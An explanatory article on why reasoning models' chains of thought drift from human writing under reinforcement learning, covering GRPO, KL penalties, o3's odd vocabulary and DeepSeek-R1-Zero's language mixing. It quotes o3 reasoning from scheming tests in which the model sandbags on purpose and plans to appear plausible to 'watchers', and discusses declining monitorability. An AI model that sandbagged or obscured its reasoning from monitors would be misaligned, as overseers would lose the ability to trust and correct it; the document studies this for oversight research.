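# Unusual vocabulary and language drift in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

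## What keeps a reasoning model's language close to human writing during training?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are examples. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the training procedure makes the text of successful attempts more likely. At first the chain of thought reads much like human writing, but over a long training run it can become odd, sometimes too odd to follow. This matters because developers and outside testers read chains of thought to find out how a model reached an answer and whether it is misbehaving.

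Four kinds of oddity need explaining. Language mixing is the use of more than one human language within one chain of thought. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, shows DeepSeek V3.2 putting the Chinese 至少 ("at least") into English reasoning about a logic puzzle. Telegraphic phrasing drops verbs, articles or spaces, as when o3 wrote in a test that it could "sabotage in more direct way". Lexical drift is a change in which words a model uses and how often, as in o3's "illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", an extreme case. Semantic drift is a change in what a model uses a word to mean, as when o3 uses "watchers" for whoever might be reading its reasoning. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, quotes all three o3 examples. OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training,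 evaluation, and oversight*, traced the new sense of "watchers" to o3's reinforcement learning, where it grew more common as training went on.

### From predicting text to solving problems

Every reasoning model starts as a base model, which has done nothing but learn to predict text. Training takes it through a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adjusts its parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The finished model can put a probability on any continuation y of any opening x, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens:

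P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model generates text by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. The text resembles human writing because the model learned the probabilities from human writing. The underlying pattern of what people write, in which contexts and how often, is called the human-text distribution.

That distribution is much broader than good prose. According to the supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the base model for DeepSeek-R1 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, with a large share of mathematics and code. Web text on that scale includes lecture notes, chat logs and bilingual forum threads, so the base model assigns some probability to clipped phrases and mixed languages before any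 reinforcement learning begins. The text is also not purely human, since DeepSeek noticed that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning changes the probabilities without giving the model a passage to imitate. The model writes one complete attempt at a problem, called a rollout, and a program scores the result. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the scoring rule for R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Half of the rule covers the final answer, which must match the known solution in mathematics or pass the test cases in programming. The other half covers format and requires the reasoning to appear between two tags. What the model writes between the tags has no effect on the score, so clear English and a jumble of two languages score the same if both end in the right number. DeepSeek deliberately left the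 reasoning unscored because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model, and it wanted to see what would develop without them.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes as follows.

1. The current model writes a group of rollouts for the same question. R1-Zero wrote 16.
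2. The scoring program gives each rollout i a reward rᵢ.
3. The training program converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how the rollout did against the rest of its group:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of group) / (standard deviation of group)

4. It copies that single number to every token of the rollout.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less. A clipping rule limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model, and a KL penalty charges for distance from a reference model.

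Suppose that 4 of the 16 rollouts reach the right answer and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A format reward that all 16 earn doesn't change these advantages, because it raises every reward and the mean by the same amount. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of enlarging the advantages on questions where nearly all rollouts get the same result. For example, if only one of the 16 rollouts succeeds, it gets an advantage of 3.87.

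The fourth step matters most for language. The logarithm of a rollout's probability is a sum over its tokens:

log P(rollout) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + log P(token 3) + …

GRPO multiplies the push on this sum by Aᵢ, so every token's term gets the same multiplier: Aᵢ,₁ = Aᵢ,₂ = … = Aᵢ. The version in *DeepSeekMath* also divides by the length of the rollout, so a token in a long rollout counts for less than one in a short rollout, but tokens within the same rollout still count equally. *FIPO* (2026), which proposes a finer-grained alternative, describes this as uniform credit for every step, whatever the step contributed.

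Proximal Policy Optimization, the older standard, can credit individual tokens differently because it trains a second network to estimate, partway through a rollout, how well it is likely to end. DeepSeek dropped this network partly to save memory and partly because models often reverse themselves in a long chain of thought, which makes the ending hard to predict from the middle. *DeepSeekMath* also reports that scoring each reasoning step separately worked better than scoring only the outcome. For R1-Zero, however, DeepSeek avoided learned scoring models because it had seen models exploit the scorers' errors in large training runs.

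GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so its credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a rollout caused its success, is very crude. In a correct solution of 5,000 tokens, the decisive substitution, the commas and a stray "marinade" all receive +1.73. In a failed rollout from the same group, the stray word receives −0.58. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, updates to the probability of a word that doesn't affect success should cancel on average over many groups, but chance can still leave the word more probable than it was.

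The reward does nothing to keep the model's language close to human writing, but the model's starting point, supervised fine-tuning on readable examples, and the KL penalty can.

### The starting point

GRPO reinforces only what the model itself has written, so a phrase with negligible probability does not appear in any rollout and cannot be reinforced. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this alone keeps a model fairly close to the original. They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They trained some copies using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and others to imitate example answers to the same prompts. Among copies that did equally well on the new task, those trained with GRPO had stayed closer to the original model and kept more of their earlier abilities.

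Their explanation is that many different texts solve the same problem. A model that learns from its own samples shifts probability among solutions that were already likely, while imitation moves it towards the examples, whatever they look like. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that this type of reinforcement learning converges to the successful solution nearest to the original model.

This is good evidence for a real pull, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured total divergence and benchmark scores, not vocabulary. Total divergence can stay small even when a model conspicuously overuses a word. For example, a word that rises from one token in ten million to one in a thousand adds less than 0.01 to the average divergence per token, though a reader would notice it on every page.

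The pull toward human writing also weakens as training goes on. Each round samples from the current model, not the base model, so a phrase that became slightly more likely in earlier rounds is more likely to appear and be reinforced again. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for this kind of training, observes that models trained on long chains of thought can diverge significantly from the initial model. DeepSeek observes the same about runs of thousands of steps.

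### Supervised fine-tuning on readable examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate chosen example texts. It uses the same prediction task as base model training, but on far fewer, more carefully selected texts. It can change a model a lot, which makes it a powerful way to set a style, but a model trained on odd reasoning will reproduce the oddities.

R1-Zero had no such stage. For its successor R1, DeepSeek prepared several thousand "cold-start" examples, as described in the *Nature* supplement. The company collected R1-Zero's own rollouts and kept those with correct answers and a readable format, filtering out repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model used their rewrites as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the output. DeepSeek also instructed the model doing the rewriting to translate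 the reasoning into the language of the question. The motive was mainly commercial, as users find such reasoning more engaging, and DeepSeek conceded that R1-Zero's raw text might have potential that the human style lacks. As a result of the rewriting, R1 writes "I" more often, while R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person.

The weakness of fine-tuning is that it ends before reinforcement learning begins, and no part of GRPO compares later rollouts with the fine-tuning examples. DeepSeek still saw language mixing increase during reinforcement learning in a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the cold-start data, when no other measure was in place to limit it.

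After the first stage of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek ran a second, much larger round of fine-tuning. It used about 600,000 reasoning samples, from which the company had removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, and about 200,000 samples of other kinds. According to the supplement, DeepSeek ran this round on the original base model, so it discarded the drifted parameters and carried over only text that had passed the filters.

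### The KL penalty and its moving reference

The KL penalty works inside each update. The training program keeps a frozen copy of some earlier model, the reference, and charges the model in training for assigning different probabilities to text than the reference does. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the charge for a single token:

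penalty at token t ≈ β × (log P_model(token t) − log P_reference(token t))

The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the reference model gives "marinade" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the model being trained gives it 1 in 100. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by 4.6, so with β at 0.001 the penalty is 0.0046, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer. (GRPO estimates the divergence slightly differently, which gives 3.6 here instead of 4.6.) The penalty is the same whether the new token is part of a better idea or is just a strange word.

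In principle even a weak penalty should do a good deal for wording. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the distribution that a model would reach if training under the penalty ran to perfection:

P*(y) ∝ P_reference(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Two rollouts with the same reward r have the same exponential factor, so their relative odds stay the same as under the reference. If the reference is the base model, and it writes a correct solution in plain English a thousand times as often as the same solution with "marinade" scattered through it, the perfectly trained model keeps that ratio, however small β is. Odd words that don't increase the reward would therefore stay rare.

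Real training takes a limited number of noisy steps and does not reach the optimum. During those steps, a small β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the base model, corrects drift only faintly. A larger β would hold the model closer to the base model but would also stop it from improving. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this tradeoff exact for REINFORCE, the simpler algorithm on which GRPO builds. For the model to come within a small distance ε of the best possible reward, the penalty must shrink in proportion to ε. In the case the paper constructs, a penalty that small lets the probability of the best answers collapse before it pulls the model back noticeably. The theorem is about answers, not style, but the penalty has no separate coefficient for style, so it constrains wording just as weakly.

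Developers have mostly favoured improvement over closeness to the initial model, and have weakened or removed the KL penalty. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, at 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and at 0.001 for R1-Zero a year later. NVIDIA used 0.0001 in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), and *DAPO* removed the penalty on the grounds that reasoning models move far from the initial model anyway. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among those who have since dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. *APO* (2025), however, compared training with and without the penalty and found that the model without it learned faster and led for most of the run, then got worse as it moved away from the reference model and lost earlier knowledge.

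How closely the penalty keeps a model to its base model depends on the reference as well as on β, because the reference can change during training. In its published settings for a 32-billion-parameter version of R1-Zero, DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. With 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, there were about 205,000 rollouts between replacements. The penalty measured distance from the base model for the first 400 steps. At step 400 the model in training became its own reference, so the penalty fell to zero and no longer applied to any odd habits that had developed by then. After that, no term in the objective compared the model with the base model.

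A moving reference limits how fast a model's language drifts, but not how far it drifts in total. Suppose the reference is updated every 400 steps, and an odd word's probability doubles in each interval. The word's log-probability never exceeds the current reference's by more than log 2, or 0.69, so with β at 0.001 the penalty per use stays below 0.0007. After ten intervals, the word is 1,024 times as probable as it was in the base model. With a fixed reference, the penalty would by then be ten times as large, which is still small at this β, but it would keep rising for as long as the word's probability did.

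DeepSeek deliberately updated the reference model during training so that the model being trained could explore over thousands of steps while staying stable between updates. *Scaling Up RL* gives a similar reason: the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference also discourages useful changes, and it can come to dominate training. Theory supports updating the reference as a way to increase reward. Huang and colleagues prove that, with repeated resets, small and strongly penalised steps can add up to an optimum far from the base model.

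Ackermann and colleagues show how the resets weaken the penalty. If the first stretch of training reaches its optimum, the result is P₁ ∝ P₀ × exp(r/β), where P₀ is the original model, r is the reward and β is the penalty coefficient. The second stretch starts from P₁ and applies the same factor again, giving P₂ ∝ P₀ × exp(2r/β). After i stretches, the model matches the optimum of a single run with a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/i. The full-size R1-Zero used the same coefficient (0.001) and reset interval (400 steps) as the 32-billion-parameter run, and it trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 stretches. Its effective coefficient towards the base model would then be 0.001/26, or roughly 0.00004. This is a rough estimate at best, since 400 steps are unlikely to bring any stretch to its optimum.

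## Which odd words did OpenAI's o3 use, and what did they mean?

OpenAI shows users only a summary of o3's chain of thought. Outsiders know the original wording mainly from a 2025 study in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research looked for scheming, where a model secretly works against its instructions, and published samples of the reasoning. Of the odd words in those samples, "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "marinade" cluster in ungrammatical passages. "Watchers", "scoreboard", "aggregator" and "Redwood" appear in sentences that still make an argument, but their meanings have shifted.

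### Words in broken passages

1a3orn reproduces a sample that starts with o3 guessing how testers will check its work, "Maybe they will rely on our tests only; but vantage illusions parted". o3 soon repeats "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times. These are all English words, and "illusions" could be the subject of the verb "parted", but "vantage illusions parted" has no reading that makes sense as a claim about the tests.

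In a longer sample, o3 falls into such a passage and then recovers. The model has deliberately answered questions wrongly, which testers call sandbagging, and now has to state whether it did so. It considers what the testers could detect, in shorter and shorter clauses: "they can compute disclaim—they escalate—they vantage—they escalate—they disclaim". The clauses keep the pattern of "they" plus a verb, but "vantage" is a noun, and there is nothing for "they" to disclaim. After more than ten repetitions, o3 writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back". It then returns to the question and reasons that it "obviously" shows sandbagging, since it withheld ability on purpose.

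The same words also appear when the subject is unrelated to honesty or testing. In o3's reasoning about a chemistry question, ordinary remarks about the geometry of a carbon ring alternate with lines such as "Let's marinade" and "But vantage illusions parted".

"Marinade" seems to have more than one meaning. In "Let's marinade" it stands where a person might write "let's think", much as people talk of letting an idea marinate. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, also used it as a noun that seems to mean a requirement. While planning a program, it wrote that it must "ensure marinade", followed by a colon and the name of a model that the program had to call. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, came across the word many times in GPT-5's reasoning and could not determine what it meant.

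Asking the models what the words mean has not helped. One user showed GPT-5 the sentence and was told that "marinade" was shorthand for a hard requirement. Another asked several times and got unrelated answers. A third gave o3 a string of eight of its odd words and told it to think until it had worked them out. o3 tried word lengths, first letters and synonyms, suggested that the phrase was nonsense, and then wrote a string of the same words 14 times without commenting on the similarity. These failures are weak evidence that the words are meaningless, because a model that explains its own wording afterwards may be guessing like any other reader. They do mean that o3's own explanations can't be used to compile a dictionary of its vocabulary.

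"Disclaim" and "illusions" are easier to interpret when the surrounding sentence is intact. In a transcript that OpenAI released from an earlier stage of o3's training, the model suggests that "ChatGPT is designed to disclaim illusions of oversight". This roughly means "deny that anyone is monitoring it", a reading supported by o3's later prediction that ChatGPT would answer "no" if asked whether it was being tested. Readers therefore have to interpret each use in context, because the same word can be meaningful in one sentence and meaningless in another.

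### How the researchers counted

The scheming study also measured how unusual o3's vocabulary was. For each word, the researchers compared its rate in the chains of thought with its rate in web text from around 2017, which is old enough that language models had written almost none of it:

ratio = (uses of the word ÷ all words, in o3's reasoning) / (uses of the word ÷ all words, in web text)

A ratio of 1 means that o3 used a word as often as people on the web did. 1a3orn reproduces ratios for "marinade" of 8,344 on science questions and 6,943 on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The ratio for "overshadow" on the science questions was higher, up to about 60,000.

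Suppose, for illustration, that "marinade" occurs once in two million words of web text. At a ratio of 8,344, it would appear about once every 240 words, or a dozen times in a 3,000-word chain of thought. At a ratio of 6,943, it would appear about once every 288 words.

Those figures are averages, and the words are not spread evenly across transcripts. A chain of thought stuck in a loop can repeat a word hundreds of times, so a few loops could greatly raise the ratio even if most transcripts contained the word once or not at all. The share of transcripts with at least one "marinade" would also be useful, because it would show how often someone reading o3's reasoning would encounter the problem.

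Choosing strange samples to print cannot explain the counts, because picking the oddest passages out of thousands does not raise an average over all of them by a factor of several thousand. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who worked on the study, adds that it paired nearly all its hand-picked transcripts with randomly selected ones. The passages people quote most often are still extreme cases.

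o3 used "marinade" about 20% more often on science questions than on alignment tests, so its use of the word cannot be a reaction to being tested for misbehaviour. 1a3orn takes this as evidence that o3 does not use the word to hide its reasoning.

This kind of ratio compares how often a word appears, regardless of its meaning. Most uses of "marinade" on the web are presumably about cooking, so the web may provide no baseline for whatever o3 means by it. And if a model used "watchers" as often as people do, but always to mean the program that grades its answers, the ratio would be 1 and the method would not detect the change in meaning.

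### Words with a shifted sense

The words in the second group are hard to find because the sentences around them read normally. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Anyone who skims a transcript will notice "disclaim" and "illusions".

The best-known example comes from a test in which o3 is planning to do badly on purpose: "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." o3 doesn't say who the watchers are. Two readers of 1a3orn's essay objected that this wording isn't idiosyncratic. One read it as ordinary religious language, of the kind people use for unseen beings who read minds, and the other thought that any intelligent writer would allow for the possibility of being read. They have a point about this sentence, where "watchers" can simply mean people who watch. A single use can't show that a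 word's meaning has changed, which requires a comparison over time like the one Schoen and Nitishinskaya made.

o3 also used the word "Redwood". Redwood Research is a real AI safety organisation, and METR found that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being tested but credited the test to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to apply the name to almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. In the five test scenarios they studied most closely, "Redwood" was more frequent than "OpenAI", and in one of them it reached about 0.35 uses per 1,000 tokens. Its uses varied by scenario but mostly concerned deception, evaluation or alignment. Some came up when the model was recalling "similar tasks" that it may have imagined.

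If they are right, o3 uses "Redwood" as a general term for tests of this kind, much as people use a brand name for every product of its type. A simpler possible explanation is that o3 means Redwood Research, which has published well-known experiments on deceptive models. A model trained on text about those experiments might reasonably guess that Redwood is behind the next one. When o3 writes that a dataset "might come from Redwood RL research", either explanation fits. Uses in which the name could not refer to the organisation would support the broader sense, but the published samples contain few of them. The difference matters to anyone who searches transcripts for the name, because a match may refer only to a suspected test, not to who wrote it.

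Readers also disagree about "Myself", which o3 capitalizes and often uses as the subject of a sentence. Schoen thinks the model frequently uses it to mean the writer of the chain of thought, as distinct from ChatGPT, the assistant that answers the user. Some published lines support this. In one, o3 writes "But Myself (analysis channel) is internal", where the analysis channel is the part of the output that holds the reasoning. In another transcript, it discusses ChatGPT in the third person and tries to predict what ChatGPT would say. But "Myself as ChatGPT may circumvent that" treats the two as the same, and in "Myself want to pass (complete tasks)" the word could simply mean "I". OpenAI's instructions to the model begin by telling it that it is ChatGPT, which, as Schoen acknowledges, makes the evidence harder to interpret. The distinction is probably real in some transcripts, but readers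 can't assume it holds in all of them.

### How the words changed during training

To find out when these habits arose, Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. These were saved during a part of o3's reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. They gave each checkpoint the same five tests. In one, the model records measurements that break a limit and is under pressure to falsify the log. In another, it plays a repeated game in which it can cooperate or cheat. The others are an impossible coding task, a quiz on which a high score has unwelcome consequences, and a survey whose answers the model must later copy out for a safety board.

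Researchers tracked four words, "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", and recorded how often each referred to something outside the test scenario. In the repeated game, for example, "scoreboard" could mean a display of the players' points, which would be part of the scenario, or whatever was grading the model, which would be outside it.

The words were rare early in this stretch of training, but o3 used them more often as it went on, which is lexical drift. A growing share of the uses also referred to something outside the story, which looks like semantic drift. OpenAI was not training o3 on alignment tests at the time, so the model must have picked up the habit on other tasks and carried it over to the tests.

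The second change, however, may have happened partly because o3 began to reason more about graders and monitors in general over the same period, whatever words it used. If a model talks about graders more often, a larger share of its uses of almost any scoring word will refer to them, even if the word still means the same thing. The use of "reward" supports this explanation. It is the standard reinforcement learning term for the score, so o3 didn't need to stretch its meaning to use it for an outside grader, yet its use changed in the same way as that of the other three words.

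"Scoreboard" and "aggregator" are better evidence of a real change in meaning. An aggregator combines items from several sources, and English speakers do not normally use the word for a grader. A cleaner test would take only the passages about a grader and count which noun the model used for it at each checkpoint. If "aggregator" replaced "grader" during training, the vocabulary must have changed, because the subject was held fixed.

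The result also covers only five scenarios, all of which encourage a model to think about oversight. It shows that o3's terms for the people and programs that judge it changed during reinforcement learning, but not whether its vocabulary for chemistry or programming changed in the same way.

### Where the long repetitions came from

Schoen has since argued that reinforcement learning for capabilities changed which words o3 used and what they meant, while the long repetitions of "disclaim" and "illusions" came mostly from the safety training that followed. The safety training included supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought, so it acted directly on the wording of the reasoning, unlike the earlier reinforcement learning.

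Schoen reports that words such as "Myself" and "Redwood" were already common in o3 after capability training, but that long repetitions were much rarer than in the version OpenAI released. Schoen compares the reasoning at that earlier stage to notes typed in a hurry on a phone, in a private shorthand that nobody else could read. The difference between the two versions surprised Schoen, who had gathered from OpenAI's papers and statements that safety training had little effect on how readable the reasoning was.

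The part of this claim about meaning rests on the checkpoint study and is only as reliable as that study. The part about repetition is less certain. OpenAI has released only a few transcripts from before safety training, and the absence of loops in so few can't establish how rare loops were. Schoen has seen many more, so the report deserves some weight, but outsiders can't check it against published repetition rates for each stage because there are none. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of safety training from that of anything else OpenAI changed between the two versions. To isolate it, OpenAI could apply the safety training to one of two copies of the same checkpoint and count the loops each copy produces on the same questions.

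It is also unclear why safety training would have this effect. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a model to imitate examples moves it further from its starting point than reinforcement learning does, so fine-tuning could plausibly have disturbed habits that o3 had already formed. But their result gives no reason to expect repetition in particular.

o3 was already using "vantage" and "illusions" before safety training, though only one or two at a time. The samples that Schoen and Nitishinskaya print all come from before that stage. In one, o3 writes that testers "can inspect vantage of conversation", and in another it refers to "the final reward of this conversation (makes illusions)". If Schoen is right, safety training increased its use of words that reinforcement learning had already made common. The frequency ratios don't show how much safety training added, because the figures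 for "marinade" don't separate isolated uses from loops.

### Later OpenAI models

Several of the words reappeared in GPT-5, probably because it learned partly from o3 or from o3's reasoning. In a passage that METR chose as an extreme example, GPT-5 writes "Now overshadow" and "Ear illusions" between ordinary steps as it plans some code. It also does something new in this passage, repeatedly writing an empty pair of quotation marks where a noun should be. For example, it writes that it will maintain something but never names the thing. METR's transcripts also contain long rows of dots. A reader who commented on 1a3orn's essay counted them and found that nearly every block had exactly 16, so the dots are unlikely to be a tally of anything.

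In November 2025 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. The model still used the word "illusions", but in a sentence that made sense. While considering whether to reuse known solutions to programming problems without testing them first, it noted that "some may be invalid due to banned crates or code illusions". A crate is a package of code in the Rust programming language, and "code illusions" probably means code that looks correct but isn't. Another sample has clipped grammar but no odd words: "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops".

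METR saw limited evidence that such language was less common than in GPT-5, and described the reasoning as broadly similar. It had 81 transcripts with visible reasoning from two different checkpoints, 31 from research engineering tasks and 50 from two sets of tests for misbehaviour. The sample was too small for METR to draw a confident conclusion. There is even less evidence for GPT-5.2. A 2026 paper on whether models can control their reasoning includes two of its chains of thought, and neither contains any of o3's characteristic words.

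GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, had a different oddity. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the safety report that accompanied the release, passes on a measurement by Apollo Research of how much of the reasoning was in non-Latin scripts such as Chinese or Cyrillic:

| Model | Share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
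| GPT-5.2 (a version labelled Robin Alpha) | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

In GPT-5.3-Codex, the share of foreign tokens was 34 times as high as in GPT-5, which means about 55 in a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens instead of one or two. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in context, replacing an English word in an otherwise English sentence. They were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, so these loops still occurred several models after o3.

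This measure misses any switch into French, Spanish or another language in Latin script. It also counts tokens, and a tokeniser may split one foreign word into several, so the share of foreign words could be lower than the share of foreign tokens. Neither problem is likely to explain a 34-fold difference between models from the same company. The setting matters more, because Apollo was testing for deception and sabotage, and the rate in everyday use could be quite different.

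OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) include evaluations of monitorability, which is whether a second model can infer what the first one did from its chain of thought. On average, GPT-5.5 scored about as well as earlier models in the GPT-5 series, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about as well as GPT-5.5. These scores are weak evidence about vocabulary, because the second model, GPT-5 Thinking, may understand wording that would confuse a human reader, or may find the one fact it needs in a passage that is otherwise unreadable.

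Monitorability then fell with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI mainly describes a change in how much the model writes, not in which words it chooses. Astra's chains of thought are often shorter, and more often "empty or nearly empty", according to the card as quoted by The Stack, a technology news site. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was hiding a second line of reasoning inside ordinary text.

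One user's account suggests that Astra's wording may also be odd. Bold Data's *GPT-6 Astra* describes some of the model's visible thinking as "dense word-soup", with few spaces and barely readable sentence fragments. However, the passage it quotes is a message from one running instance of Astra to another, so it is only indirect evidence about the model's chain of thought.

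## Why did DeepSeek-R1-Zero mix languages, and did the mixing help?

Language mixing is easier to study than o3's vocabulary because DeepSeek released R1-Zero for anyone to run, and a program can distinguish Chinese characters from Latin letters without interpreting the text. R1-Zero probably mixed languages because its base model was good at both Chinese and English and its reward didn't depend on which one it used. Experiments on other models show that this kind of training can also make a model use whichever language produces more correct answers. The evidence that mixing itself improves reasoning is weaker, because many of the tests compare a language the model is good at with one it is bad at.

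### How R1-Zero reasoned

R1-Zero's training rewarded only correct answers and format, and the prompt shown in *DeepSeek-R1* did not specify a language. The training questions were all in Chinese or English.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer and contained far more self-correction. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest the model is rechecking its work, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and their number rose to five to seven times its starting level. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and surged after step 8,000. These are raw counts, so part of the growth must come from the chains being longer. In one sample, an intermediate version of the model wrote in the middle of its algebra, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

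DeepSeek also reported that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and occasionally combined Chinese and English in one chain of thought. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* suggests this happened because the base model learned mostly from Chinese and English text and no reward encouraged it to keep to one language. This explains why R1-Zero mixed those two languages and not others, since GRPO can reinforce only what the model already writes. But it can't explain an increase in mixing during training, since the base model's data stayed the same throughout.

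Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured mixing in ten models at different stages of development. They posed the 500 mathematics problems of a benchmark called MATH500 in Chinese and in English, and counted a switch wherever the text changed language, ignoring formulas. Six of the models gave these results on the Chinese questions:

| Model | Last stage of training | Questions with a switch | Switches per question | Tokens in English |
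|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Text prediction | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for right answers | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards for right answers | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rewards for right answers | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

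The three Qwen models, all from one developer, fit the idea that training on human preferences suppresses language mixing and training on right answers brings it back. Almost all the mixing was English appearing in Chinese reasoning. On the English questions, QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in 0.6% of its responses, and R1-Zero and R1 never switched.

R1-Zero switched less often than R1, which is surprising because DeepSeek built R1 to fix the problem. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason may be their use of greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. DeepSeek let R1-Zero pick less probable tokens during training, which gives an unlikely switch more chances to occur. The last column of the table also helps reconcile the two accounts, because it shows that R1-Zero wrote about twice as large a share of its tokens in English. By rough arithmetic, R1-Zero wrote about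 a hundred tokens of English each time it left Chinese, while R1 wrote about five. A reader could well have found R1-Zero's whole passages of English worse than the mostly single terms that R1 mixed in.

### How training can favour a language

Under GRPO, a language switch that has no effect on success should gain no advantage on average. But if rollouts in one language succeed more often, training favors that language, even though the reward does not depend directly on language. Suppose a model answers a Ukrainian question 16 times. It reasons in English in four rollouts and gets three right, and it reasons in Ukrainian in the other 12 and also gets three right. The average advantage is +0.77 for the English rollouts and −0.26 for the Ukrainian ones, so English becomes more probable.

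Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Collapse*, saw this happen. They translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian, and trained small models on each version with GRPO. After removing formulas, they counted the share of words in the script of the question's language. The results for Llama-3.2-3B Instruct were:

| Language of the questions | Accuracy before and after | Share of words in that language before and after |
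|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Korean | 46.8% → 61.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% |
| Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 97.9% → 0.3% |

In the Ukrainian run, the model switched to reasoning in English between steps 100 and 250, and its accuracy rose sharply over the same period. The timing suggests that the switch improved its accuracy.

Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplifies the imbalance between languages in the base model's training data, but one of their own results is an exception. Qwen-2.5 1.5B was far better at these problems in English than in Ukrainian, by an even wider margin than Llama, yet 99.3% of its words were still Ukrainian after training. Being better in another language is therefore not enough to make a model switch to it. Qwen may have answered Ukrainian questions in English so rarely that GRPO had nothing to reinforce.

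Qwen drifted further from Korean when it trained on harder problems. After 1,000 steps on the Korean arithmetic problems alone, it still wrote 88% of its words in Korean when tested on a translated MATH500. With more difficult problems added to the training set, the share was 69% after 1,000 steps and 2.1% after 2,000, while accuracy rose well above that of the model trained on arithmetic alone.

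These experiments show that rewarding correct answers can change a model's language, but they are an imperfect match for R1-Zero. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and most of the large changes replaced one language with another instead of mixing the two. The use of Chinese, the only one of the three languages that R1-Zero used, hardly declined.

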